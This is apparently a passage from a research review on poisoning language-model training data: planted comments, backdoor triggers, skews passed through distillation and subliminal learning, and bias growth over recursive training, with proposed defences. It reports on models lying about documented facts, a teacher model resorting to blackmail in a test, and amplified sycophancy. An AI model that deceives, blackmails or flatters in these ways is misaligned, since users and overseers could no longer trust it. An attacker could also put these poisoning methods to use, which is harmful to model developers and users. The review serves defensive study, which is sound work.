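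Clean text hardly weakens a backdoor with a rare trigger, because it seldom contains the trigger, and it can even help the backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, all written for a user called Michael by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists for other users, written by the model without those instructions, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They attribute this to the contrast with the clean lists, from which the model could learn that German went with the name and not with the task. When they removed the name from the poisoned examples, the effect disappeared.

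An auditor who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone could find nothing wrong, because the effect appears only once clean data is mixed in.

A comment praising Citroen has to compete with every honest comparison of Citroen and Renault, so its effect probably depends on its share of the text on that subject.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four existing models, of up to 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of true and false statements about 52 well-known subjects, such as the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27–33% when half were false, and over 55% when at least 90% were false. They had already learned the right answers in their original training, which probably explains why they still favoured the true answer when half the statements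 were false. Neither side would have that advantage if the statements were about which of two car makers to prefer.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors all followed one false rule and were as common as the correct solutions, the models showed no real preference for the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. Random errors had less effect. When they were as common as correct solutions, the largest of the main models still gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. A campaign of planted comments resembles the false rule more than the random errors, because it keeps pushing in one direction.

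*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that models trained on conflicting claims tended to favour the claims in text whose features signalled agreement with the majority of the data.

These experiments support the idea of competition, but they do not fully separate the effect of the false text's share from the effect of its count. Churina and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so more false statements also meant fewer true ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied untargeted damage to a model's ability to predict clean text. The damage grew as a power of the poison rate, but the models they compared had the same token budget, so a higher share also meant more poison. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) does vary the count, using 40 false facts and an 8-billion-parameter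 model. The model treated 8% of the facts as true with one document per fact, 28% with 100 documents and only 32% with 500. However, the experiment did not vary the amount of true text on the same subjects.

### Count and share in the comment experiment

The base models that Graf and colleagues trained offer a more direct comparison. Because the larger models learned from more text, the same poison rate meant more planted tokens for them. The 709M model learned from about eleven times as much text as the 65M model, so it saw roughly the same number of planted tokens at a tenth of the rate:

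| Model size | Poison rate | Planted tokens, approximately | Shift in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The two models shifted by about the same amount with about the same number of planted tokens, although the planted text was ten times as diluted in the larger model's training data. The other model sizes fit this pattern fairly well. The shift grows with the number of planted tokens and levels off at around 20 points. At first glance, it seems to depend much more on the number of planted tokens than on their share of the training data.

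At least two explanations could reconcile this with competition. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would hide the effect of dilution. Or there may have been very little competition. The web contains a great deal about Boeing and Airbus, but probably few passages that state which one pilots prefer. If the planted text made up nearly all the text on that narrow question, its share of the relevant text would have been high at every poison rate.

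The second explanation would fit researchers' finding that the Pravda network's stories did best where reliable coverage was missing. It would also mean that the poison rate is a poor guide to risk. A few thousand comments might bias a model on an obscure comparison, while the same number about Crimea would have little effect among hundreds of thousands of articles. Graf and colleagues make the related point that an attacker could more easily saturate the available data in languages with little text online.

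Settling this would take an experiment that keeps the model and the planted text fixed and varies only the amount of honest text on the same subject. None of these experiments did that for a skew. Until one does, an auditor would do better to check how much of the text on a given subject comes from suspicious sources than to treat either 250 documents or 0.001% as a safe limit.

### Rewriting removes triggers but keeps claims

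Graf and colleagues tested how often poison survives when a language model rewrites web pages before training. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase at least 257 poisoned documents for each of four kinds of attack, one paragraph at a time. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents, and the trigger of an attack meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7%. The claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

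Rewriting destroyed nearly all the triggers but left most of the claims. Post-training had roughly the opposite effect, weakening the planted preferences but leaving some backdoors working. A developer who does both gets some protection against each kind of attack, though neither step was designed for that.

Rewriting may also make planted comments harder to find. Once a model has turned an article and its comments into the same encyclopaedic prose, an auditor can no longer tell which sentences came from the article's author and which from a commenter. Auditors therefore have to check for planted comments before the rewriting.

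### Defences

Graf and colleagues propose three such checks but have not measured how well any of them works. The most direct is to have text extraction software handle comments separately from the rest of the page, either dropping them or filtering them more strictly. The researchers' survey shows that a program can recognise many comment sections from a page's code, at least on common platforms. Stricter filtering may be the better choice, because dropping all comments would also lose a lot of honest discussion, including corrections to the article. Neither approach would affect a slanted article that the site's owner published.

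A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By the researchers' counts, these make up a little under 1% of crawled pages, so little text would be lost. An attacker could respond by registering accounts, but that takes more effort and gives the site a better chance of noticing. Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and using moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could reach most of them.

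The third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag pages with new comments. This is feasible because most of the addresses in a monthly crawl also appeared in earlier crawls, but the developer would have to compare the copies before deduplication removes the earlier ones.

One new comment praising Citroen would not be evidence of an attack, since honest readers post comments too. Similar praise under unrelated articles on hundreds of sites would be more suspicious. If an attacker spread the comments over several years, an auditor would have to add up the new ones across all the old crawls.

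## How a skew passes from one model to the next

A developer could remove every planted comment from its crawls and still end up with a model that has the comments' slant, because developers also train on text from older models, and one of those may have learned from the comments. Experiments on this route seem to contradict each other. In one, a student model showed a planted bias more often than the teacher model it had learned from. In another, a heavily poisoned teacher passed on almost nothing. In several more, a bias passed to the student through text that rarely or never mentioned the subject of the bias.

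### A student more biased than its teacher

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) taught a model to advertise an invented company called Gibble. When the model summarized a customer's review complaining about a broken glass, it described the problem accurately and then suggested buying from Gibble instead. An ordinary request was enough to trigger the advertising, so this behavior resembles a skew more than a backdoor.

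The teacher was Gemma2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained it further on 10,000 examples of good answers, covering 20 tasks, and added a few poisoned ones. The teacher then answered 5,000 prompts, 500 from each of ten other tasks. The researchers trained a smaller student model, Gemma2-2B, on these answers, without tampering with its training directly.

In the targeted setting, the researchers used 25 poisoned examples (0.25%), all from one of the student's ten tasks, summarizing product reviews. On new reviews, the teacher advertised Gibble 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. Neither did so on any other task. The difference is uncertain because the results varied by 7 to 10 points over three runs. But the student also advertised more often than the teacher in three further pairs that included Qwen models, once by 74.6% to 55.6%.

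The untargeted attack used 50 poisoned examples (0.5%) from across the student's tasks. The teacher advertised in 69.2% of its answers on those tasks and the student in 73.6%. The gap was much wider on tasks that neither model had trained on, where the teacher advertised 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%, six times as often. With a Qwen teacher and a Gemma student, the figures were 1.6% and 46.8%, or 29 times as often. That multiple is so large mainly because the teacher's rate was so low. The more worrying result is that students advertised in a third to a half of their answers on unfamiliar tasks.

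### Why the bias grew

According to Chaudhari and colleagues, the advertising spread to new tasks because the student saw advertisements in many different kinds of answers and so learned to advertise in general. They also found that "Gibble" was often among the 64 most likely next tokens when a poisoned model wrote an answer, but never when a clean model did. Training the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text raised its advertising rate by up to four points.

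A simpler reason may be that the student's training data contained far more biased examples than the teacher's. The teacher was trained on 10,000 examples, 25 of which contained advertisements. If it then advertised at its tested rate while writing for the student, about 347 of its 500 review summaries contained an advertisement. That is 6.9% of the student's training data, nearly 28 times the proportion in the teacher's data. In the untargeted setting, the teacher's 50 poisoned examples became roughly 3,460 of the student's 5,000.

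The teacher's new training data also contained little text that could counteract the poisoned examples. Its 20 tasks did not overlap with the student's ten, so the 25 poisoned examples seem to have been the only review summaries in that data. If the teacher had also trained on thousands of unpoisoned summaries, it might have learned much less of the skew and so had less to pass on.

The researchers also tested biases with no fixed wording, which are harder to spot than an advertisement for a named company. They trained a Gemma teacher to suggest meat dishes when it summarised recipe reviews, even for vegetarian recipes. The teacher did so 46.8% of the time, and its Qwen student 72.4%. When they trained the teacher to set children's poems in the United States, the rates were 76.0% and 89.0%. Restrictions at their organisation kept them from testing political slants. In the advertising experiments,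 the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general knowledge tests, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

### A poisoned teacher with almost nothing to pass on

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, used a higher poison rate and got nearly the opposite result. They poisoned 2% of the data used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, aiming to change its opinion of a politician, make it misstate a mathematical constant, or make it call one technology company the best. They then gave the model general prompts, as a developer collecting synthetic text would, and counted how many answers contained the planted content.

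The reported share is under 0.1%. The detailed results for ordinary attacks are sometimes higher, ranging from 0 to 1.10%, but all are below the 2% that went in.

The constant is the clearest case. After one kind of poisoning, the teacher gave the wrong value in every test, but that value appeared in only 0.22% of the synthetic text. The results for the technology company are weaker evidence, because ordinary poisoning made the teacher recommend it in at most 5.26% of tests, so there was little bias to pass on.

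Liang and colleagues argue that the bias fails to spread because few prompts touch the poisoned subjects. They examined more than 4.3 million prompts from public post-training datasets and found that between 0.00% and 0.24% touched those subjects, depending on the dataset and the subject. An attacker doesn't choose these prompts, so they argue that even a 40% poison rate would not help the bias spread. They also built a stronger attack that made the planted content appear in answers to unrelated prompts. In many tests, it reached more than half of the synthetic text.

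### How often the prompts call up the skew

The two results fit together once the prompts come into the calculation:

share of synthetic text that is skewed = share of prompts on the subject × share of answers to those prompts that are skewed

| Experiment | Prompts on the subject | Skewed answers to those prompts | Skewed share of all synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhari and colleagues, targeted | 10% | 69.4% | about 6.9% |
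| Chaudhari and colleagues, untargeted | 100% | 69.2% | about 69% |
| Liang and colleagues, ordinary poisoning | 0.00–0.24% | up to 100% | 0–1.10% |

Suppose a teacher slants 70% of its answers about printers towards HP. A developer building a general chatbot asks it 100,000 questions, of which 0.1% are about printers. The developer gets 100 answers about printers, and the 70 slanted ones make up 0.07% of all the answers. An office supplier building a shopping assistant asks the same teacher 100,000 questions, but 10% of them are about printers, so it gets 7,000 slanted answers, or 7% of the total.

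The general chatbot isn't necessarily safe, though. In both cases, 70% of the printer answers in the student's training data lean the same way. The chatbot's student is trained on fewer of them, but a bigger synthetic dataset would change that. With ten million questions, the teacher would generate 7,000 slanted answers about printers, still only 0.07% of the text. In the experiments with planted comments, the size of the shift followed the number of planted tokens more closely than their share of the training text. If that also holds for synthetic text, the low percentages that Liang and colleagues found are less reassuring for a large dataset than for a small one.

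Some skews concern more popular subjects. As estimated earlier, about 1.7% of Chinese conversations in WildChat began with Chinese politics, which is seven times the highest share that Liang and colleagues found for their subjects. A developer who reused those users' prompts would elicit a skew about Chinese politics fairly often.

The formula leaves out planted content that the teacher produces without a prompt on the subject. This must sometimes have happened, because 1.10% is well above 0.24%. The formula also covers only text in which the bias is visible.

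### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

In July 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass its preferences to another model through text unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

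Such a student often names cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open Qwen model they tested.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the developer trains the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen students on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats. They trained one with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model and training a small add-on, here of the smallest possible size. That student named cats 87% of the time. They updated all of the other student's parameters, and it named cats 3% of the time.

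A preference can pass from one model to another without LoRA, but LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Nief and colleagues concluded that LoRA causes the effect, because it was strongest for medium-sized LoRA add-ons and vanished when they trained the whole model. But they used the same learning rate, which sets how big each training step is, for add-ons of every size. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each size, the smallest add-ons passed on the most. With 500,000 lists, training the whole model also passed on the preference strongly.

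Feng and colleagues suggest that the preference is part of the simplest change that would make a student write the teacher's numbers. If so, anything that favours simple changes should strengthen the effect. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting point did strengthen it, although developers might expect them to protect a model from side effects. The same synthetic dataset can therefore be harmless to one developer and harmful to another, depending on how they train their models.

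A tester could easily miss the preference by asking a student about its favourite animal in the wrong setting. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same instruction, but in 12.9% when tested with no instruction. Feng and colleagues found that many students named "Qwen" as their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

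### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to the models' shared starting parameters. The teacher's preference for cats comes with small changes throughout its calculations, and some of these slightly alter which numbers it writes. If the student starts with the same parameters, learning to write those numbers shifts its parameters in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. A student that starts with different parameters can learn the same numbers through quite different changes. Cloud and colleagues supported this explanation with a mathematical argument and found no transfer between models that had started from different parameters.

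Later tests have mostly given the same result. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. The student chose each animal no more often than a Qwen model that hadn't been trained on the numbers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests on small models and found that a skew can pass through numbers without a shared base model, but the effect is then usually tiny. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students of an unbiased one. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's favoured animal more than any control did. Among those students, the typical rise was 35.3 percentage points.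 When the two models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. The strongest effects between Pythia models without a shared base often came from training so long that the students' general writing got worse.

Part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues built lists with the same mix of numbers as the teacher's, but in random order. In the Pythia models, these lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference. In the larger OLMo models they passed on only 5–36%, and earlier studies of bigger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Counting the numbers might therefore expose the signal in only some models.

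A shared base model mattered much less in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But this signal was less hidden, because the teacher's probabilities included "bear" as a possible next token even though the text never mentioned bears. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, the transfer fell sharply.

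### Stereotypes hidden in harmless stories

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested stereotypes about religion, race, gender and poverty, which are closer to a political slant than a liking for wolves is. The researchers weakened a teacher model's safety training, gave it a stereotype as an instruction, and had it write stories, computer code and solutions to mathematics problems. They filtered out any text that mentioned the group concerned, even indirectly, and trained student models on what was left. They then asked the student models questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, such as who had probably planted a bomb, so the right answer was always that nobody could know.

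Training on stories raised the students' bias scores by an average of 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. Training on code raised them by 7.9 points on average. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because each uses the highest score reached during training. Mathematics had no meaningful effect, perhaps because a teacher has few choices about what to write in a correct solution.

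Stories and code from an ordinary teacher, with its safety training intact, lowered a Llama student's score by 3 to 8 points. Stories from a teacher with weakened safety training and the stereotype raised it by about 22 points. Weakening alone did not produce most of that rise, because stories from a weakened teacher without the stereotype raised the score by only 4.7 points. A normal chat model that writes training data may therefore reduce this kind of prejudice in the student. The same may not hold for a commercial preference, because safety training doesn't teach a model to be neutral between printer makers.

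Text from the student's own model family worked best, as with the numbers. A Mistral student's score rose by 19.3 points after it trained on Mistral stories and by 6.6 after Llama stories. An OLMo student's score rose by 13.5 points after OLMo stories and fell by 2.7 after Llama stories.

Cho and colleagues also reversed the stereotypes, for example by telling the teacher that poor people are diligent instead of lazy. In open-ended answers, the laziness stereotype raised the share of biased responses by 61.6 percentage points, while the reversed version moved answers in its own direction by only 4.6. They take this as a sign that such training mainly strengthens leanings a model already has from pretraining. If they are right, this route would work best for slants already common on the web, and a long publishing campaign is meant to make a slant common.

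### A real political skew that crossed model families

Researchers deliberately biased all of these teachers. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, studied a skew that a widely available model already had. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen Square or the Uyghurs, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B refused to answer or repeated Chinese state claims, and a judging model rated it as actively lying in about 44% of cases. Conmy had it answer 20,000 prompts of the kind that Olmo 3's developers used in post-training, then trained a small Llama base model on the answers.

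Only four of the 20,000 items concerned sensitive Chinese subjects, according to the model that screened them. By the formula above, four items in 20,000 should have passed on almost none of the skew. Even without those four, the student denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, compared with about 1% for the untrained Llama model.

Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because Qwen and Llama have different base models. Conmy thought that general political content in the other answers might be responsible, but had not settled the question. Related experiments on "phantom transfer" support this explanation. In them, teacher models passed a liking for a country or a politician to unrelated models through answers that had been filtered to remove any mention of the country or politician. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint clues still in those answers,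 which people and language models could often spot. Prose can hint at an opinion in ways that a list of numbers can't, which would explain why a skew passes between model families more easily through prose.

Filtering the training data by subject did not fix Conmy's student, but adding honest answers did. Conmy wrote 660 extra prompts about China and had Google's Gemma, a more honest model on these subjects, answer them. With those answers in the training data, the student denied only about 5% of the facts. With Qwen's answers to the same prompts, it denied 48%. In a separate experiment, the teacher was a Gemma model that resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. Deleting the role-playing prompts from the student's training data made no difference, but replacing the answers to them with another model's cut the student's blackmail rate from about 26% to 8.7%. A developer who suspects a teacher's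 answers on some subject should therefore replace them with answers from another source, not just delete them.

This is encouraging, but it works only if the developer knows which subject to repair. The result also comes from one small student model, trained with LoRA at a high learning rate, so a large commercial model might inherit less of the skew.

### How far distillation can carry a skew

Distillation is now a routine part of building models. Chaudhari and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have both offered services for training a small model on a larger one's answers since 2024. Liang and colleagues find synthetic text in almost every stage of training, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and Tang and colleagues say on-policy distillation is increasingly common in post-training. Distillation can also be cheap. One of Conmy's runs, which trained an Alibaba model on 20,000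 answers from a Google model, cost about $33 before filtering.

Companies seldom publish full details of their training data, so it is hard to know how often they train their models on the output of other companies' models. Open models make this easy to do, since anyone can download one and generate as much text as they like. A quality filter built on another company's model, such as the Qwen-based filters used for JoyAI-LLM Flash, passes on less of a skew than a teacher model does, but it still affects which text the new model is trained on.

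A model can pass on a preference even without writing the training text. Feng and colleagues told a model to love owls, then had it select pairs of better and worse answers from existing datasets. Student models trained on those pairs showed the same preference in many of the tests. The brand preferences that Parikh found after DPO may have arisen in a similar way.

How a skew can pass between models depends partly on whether they share a base model. When someone adapts an open model using text from another version of the same model, even unrelated text could carry a preference. When a company pretrains a new model from scratch and then trains it on an older model's answers, the two don't share a base, so the skew would have to pass mainly through answers about its subject or related prose. A skew about politics would still have many opportunities to pass this way, but one about printers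 would have fewer unless the company is building a shopping assistant.

One skewed teacher can have many students, including some whose developers never collected any of the slanted text. Deleting that text from later crawls would not help those students. Students may also become teachers and pass the skew on, although *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that traits mostly weakened or held steady when researchers repeated subliminal transfer from model to model.

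Comparing chatbots from different companies is less useful when they learned from the same teacher model, just as it is when they were trained on the same web crawl. If five chatbots all favoured HP, an auditor would need to know which models wrote, rewrote or judged each chatbot's training text to find out whether they had learned from the same one. Usually only the developers have those records.

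## What happens over several generations of training on model text

People publish what language models write, crawlers collect it, and later models learn from it. A skew could therefore pass through many models in a row, growing or fading a little each time. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested this by training a small model on its own writing for five rounds. The model's gender stereotypes mostly grew, though unevenly and not on every measure.

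### Five rounds of biographies

The researchers began with 27,752 biographies written by people, the same number for each of 28 professions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on these biographies. The model then wrote a new set, which became the training text for the next round.

In half the runs, the model continued real biographies from their first 30 tokens, so it wrote only about 52% of the text itself. In the other half, it saw three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one. The researchers kept training the same model in some runs, and in others they started each round from the original model and trained it on the newest text.

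In the bias test, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions for each, such as nurse and physician. If it recognised 90% of the female nurses but 70% of the male ones, the gap for nurses would be 20 percentage points. The table combines the gaps for all 28 professions, giving larger gaps more weight. After training on human text alone, the combined gap was 13.2 points and the model scored 42.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

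| Start of each round | How the model wrote | Gap after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round's model | From human openings | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Previous round's model | From three examples | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Original model | From human openings | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
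| Original model | From three examples | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |

When the researchers kept training on human biographies instead, the gap stayed at about 11 to 13 points, so extra training alone doesn't explain the rise. The gap changed far more than average for some professions. In the run in the first row, the model at first recognised female nurses about 9 points more often than male nurses, and by the end this difference had grown to 43 points.

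The second row shows the condition in which the bias fell. The gap peaked at 18.8 and then returned almost to where it started, but by then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing. The model had probably lost much of its ability to tell professions apart, for both men and women. On a separate test that compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, both models that wrote from human openings ended up preferring the stereotype slightly less often than at the start. A third test showed more bias in all four conditions.

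Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before a model visibly deteriorates. The first round supports this, because the gap in the third row rose by more than four points while the MMLU score stayed level. They also point out that the text became easier for the model to predict, which is normally a good sign, but they measured this on each round's training text, much of which the model had written itself.

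The evidence that bias compounds is weaker. In the third row, nearly all of the increase came in the first round, and the gap later fell by three points and rose by four for no obvious reason. The results come without margins of error, so it is hard to tell a trend from noise. The first row looks more like compounding, perhaps because that model carried its changed parameters from one round to the next.

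### When a feedback loop settles down

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, had already worked out a condition under which such a loop stays stable. In their set-up, each round adds some new human examples and some model-made ones to a growing dataset, and the developer retrains the model on all of it. Suppose that a model is never more biased than its training data by more than some amount δ. Then, however many rounds follow,

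total growth in bias ≤ δ / (share of new examples that come from people)

The limit is 2δ if people supply half of the new examples and 10δ if they supply a tenth. The result assumes that the human examples keep the same bias throughout, so it doesn't cover a campaign that is making human text more slanted at the same time.

The size of δ depends partly on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of pictures that could show either a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always picks the likelier label will label everyone a nurse, while one that samples in proportion to its probabilities will use that label two thirds of the time, which keeps the dataset's ratio the same. Similarly, a model that gives HP a 60% chance of being the better printer would recommend HP in every article if it always wrote its top answer,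 but in 60% of articles if it sampled. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with a language model, toxicity and repetition stayed much more stable with sampling than with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording.

### Losing variety is different from gaining a skew

Most research on repeated training has been about a different problem, model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines it as the gradual decline of a model trained repeatedly on its own output, and attributes it to a steady loss of information about the real data.

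Rare material is especially easy to lose. Suppose that 2% of a model's articles about printers mention a small manufacturer, and that the next model is trained on just 100 of them. There is a 13% chance that none of the 100 mentions it. If that happens, the company will be missing from the articles of every later model in the chain. This loss of variety happens by chance, without any push towards HP or Epson.

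Keeping human text in the training data prevents much of this. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when synthetic text accumulates alongside real text instead of replacing it. However, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on such a mixture can still perform worse than one trained only on real data.

The same remedy doesn't necessarily stop a skew. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each later generation learned from articles the previous one had written. In generation 0, trained only on the human articles, 53.7% of the output leaned right. That share rose to 67.6% by generation 6 and then levelled off. By generation 10 the text was largely incoherent.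 Keeping 10% real articles in each round prevented the collapse and brought the right-leaning share down to 41.89%.

The researchers then started over with only centrist articles. Keeping 10% of them in each round again prevented collapse, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They conclude that collapse and the growing skew have separate causes. Part of the rise may simply have come from adding real articles every round, since these were all centrist and could have drawn the model closer to them. Either way, human text corrects a skew only if it is more balanced than the model.

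The first experiment also shows that a skew can grow without anyone deliberately introducing it. Before this training, GPT-2 already wrote almost no left-leaning articles. The researchers also had it always choose the most likely next words, the method Taori and Hashimoto had found less stable.

### Political lean over twenty generations

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) got a rather different result with tweets by US senators. They ran chains of 20 generations, and each generation added model-written tweets and new human tweets to a growing pool. Every generation started from a fresh small model from one of four families. They varied the political lean of the human tweets by mixing left-wing and right-wing tweets in five proportions.

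Strong leanings in either direction weakened over the generations as neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. A moderate left-wing lean grew, while a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one. These changes are consistent with the models drifting towards a position somewhat left of centre, whatever tweets they started with.

One theory predicts this kind of drift. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* compares chains of models to the passing of human culture between generations. Each learner sees a limited sample and fills the gaps with what it already expects, so those expectations gradually come to dominate what is learned. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises the formal result that if a model learns roughly as an ideal statistician would, repeated training on its own output steadily strengthens its prior biases.

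If that holds for large models, a campaign's slant would last longest where it agrees with what models already tend to say. Consistent with this, Cho and colleagues found that common stereotypes passed to student models far more easily than reversed ones. An unfamiliar preference, such as one for an obscure printer maker, might fade unless somebody kept publishing in its favour.

### Planted traits usually persist or fade

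In the largest test of deliberately planted traits, the traits grew little from one generation to the next. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and pessimism about Nvidia's shares, then trained each generation on text from the one before. Their paper is titled *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, where "idempotent" means that repeating the step changes nothing further.

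In the tests most like learning from web pages, the models wrote free-form documents, and each new generation started from the original model. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, measured from the fourth generation onwards, and this happened in 12 of 270 trials. In similar tests with chat answers, one trait lasted for 20 generations without growing, as long as each generation had enough examples.

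The rare cases of growth were also not reliably reproducible. When the researchers repeated a run that had amplified superstitious optimism, changing only the random choices after the first model, the growth didn't recur in any of ten attempts. For sycophancy, it recurred in five of ten. Models in which a trait grew also often deteriorated badly, and one ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. Developers would be unlikely to release such a model, and users would be unlikely to publish its articles.

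Preference training was the exception. Roe and colleagues used DPO to train a model to favour its latest answers over the original model's, then started the next round from the updated model. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, and the answers often stayed coherent. The traits grew because each round rewards the model for moving further from where it began, whereas ordinary imitation only trains it to copy the last generation. When every round restarted from the original model, the growth almost disappeared. This matters for companies that keep updating a chatbot from user feedback, especially if users tend to reward the trait, as they may with flattery.

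### A simple model of the loop

The following equation is only an illustration, but it shows which quantities matter:

next skew = (1 − *m*)*h* + *m* · *a* · *s*

Here *s* is the current skew, *m* is the share of the training text that models wrote, *h* is the skew of new human text, and *a* is the factor by which a skew changes when one model learns it from another, so an *a* of 1 means perfect copying. The table uses 1.1, roughly the ratio of the student's advertising rate to the teacher's in the Gibble experiment.

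If the campaign stops and the new human text is balanced, *h* is zero and each generation multiplies the skew by *m* · *a*. With *m* = 0.3 and *a* = 1.1, this factor is 0.33, so about 4% of the skew remains after three generations. If the campaign continues and *m* · *a* is below 1, the skew settles at (1 − *m*)*h* / (1 − *m* · *a*).

| Share of model text | Skew left three generations after the campaign stops | Long-run skew if the campaign continues |
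|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 1.04 times that of human text |
| 80% | 68% | 1.67 times that of human text |
| 95% | 114% | Keeps growing |

The skew grows by itself only if *m* · *a* exceeds 1. With *a* at 1.1, models would have to write more than 91% of the training text. Below that, new human text gradually dilutes an old skew, though this would take many generations at 80%. A publisher who wanted a lasting effect would therefore have to keep publishing.

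The equation leaves out several things that the experiments found:

- **The models' own leanings.** With balanced human text and no skew to begin with, the equation gives zero forever, yet GPT-2 developed a right-wing lean from balanced articles.
- **Limits on growth.** A real *a* would have to shrink as a skew approached its maximum. In the biographies experiment, much of the growth came in the first round.
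- **Changes in people.** The equation treats *h* as independent of the models, but people read what models write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found signs in real chatbot conversations that users' ideas became less varied after new model versions came out, though it calls the support for its hypothesis partial.
- **The amount of text.** In the experiments with planted comments, the number of slanted tokens seemed to matter more than their share.

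### How much of the web models now write

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated *m* for web text from 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran one AI-text detector on every page and a second on the English pages. To correct for detector errors, they estimated the error rates from texts of known origin and from crawls made before 2022, when hardly any pages should have contained AI text. They then weighted the corrected results to match the whole crawl.

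An estimated 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 27.5% among the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, compared with 11.6% among the most-linked ones.

Studies of new pages give higher figures because they leave out older ones. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages from the Internet Archive monthly and classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The marketing firm Graphite, whose figures appear in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), found that AI had written most of the text in about half of new English articles, a share that has hardly changed since early 2025.

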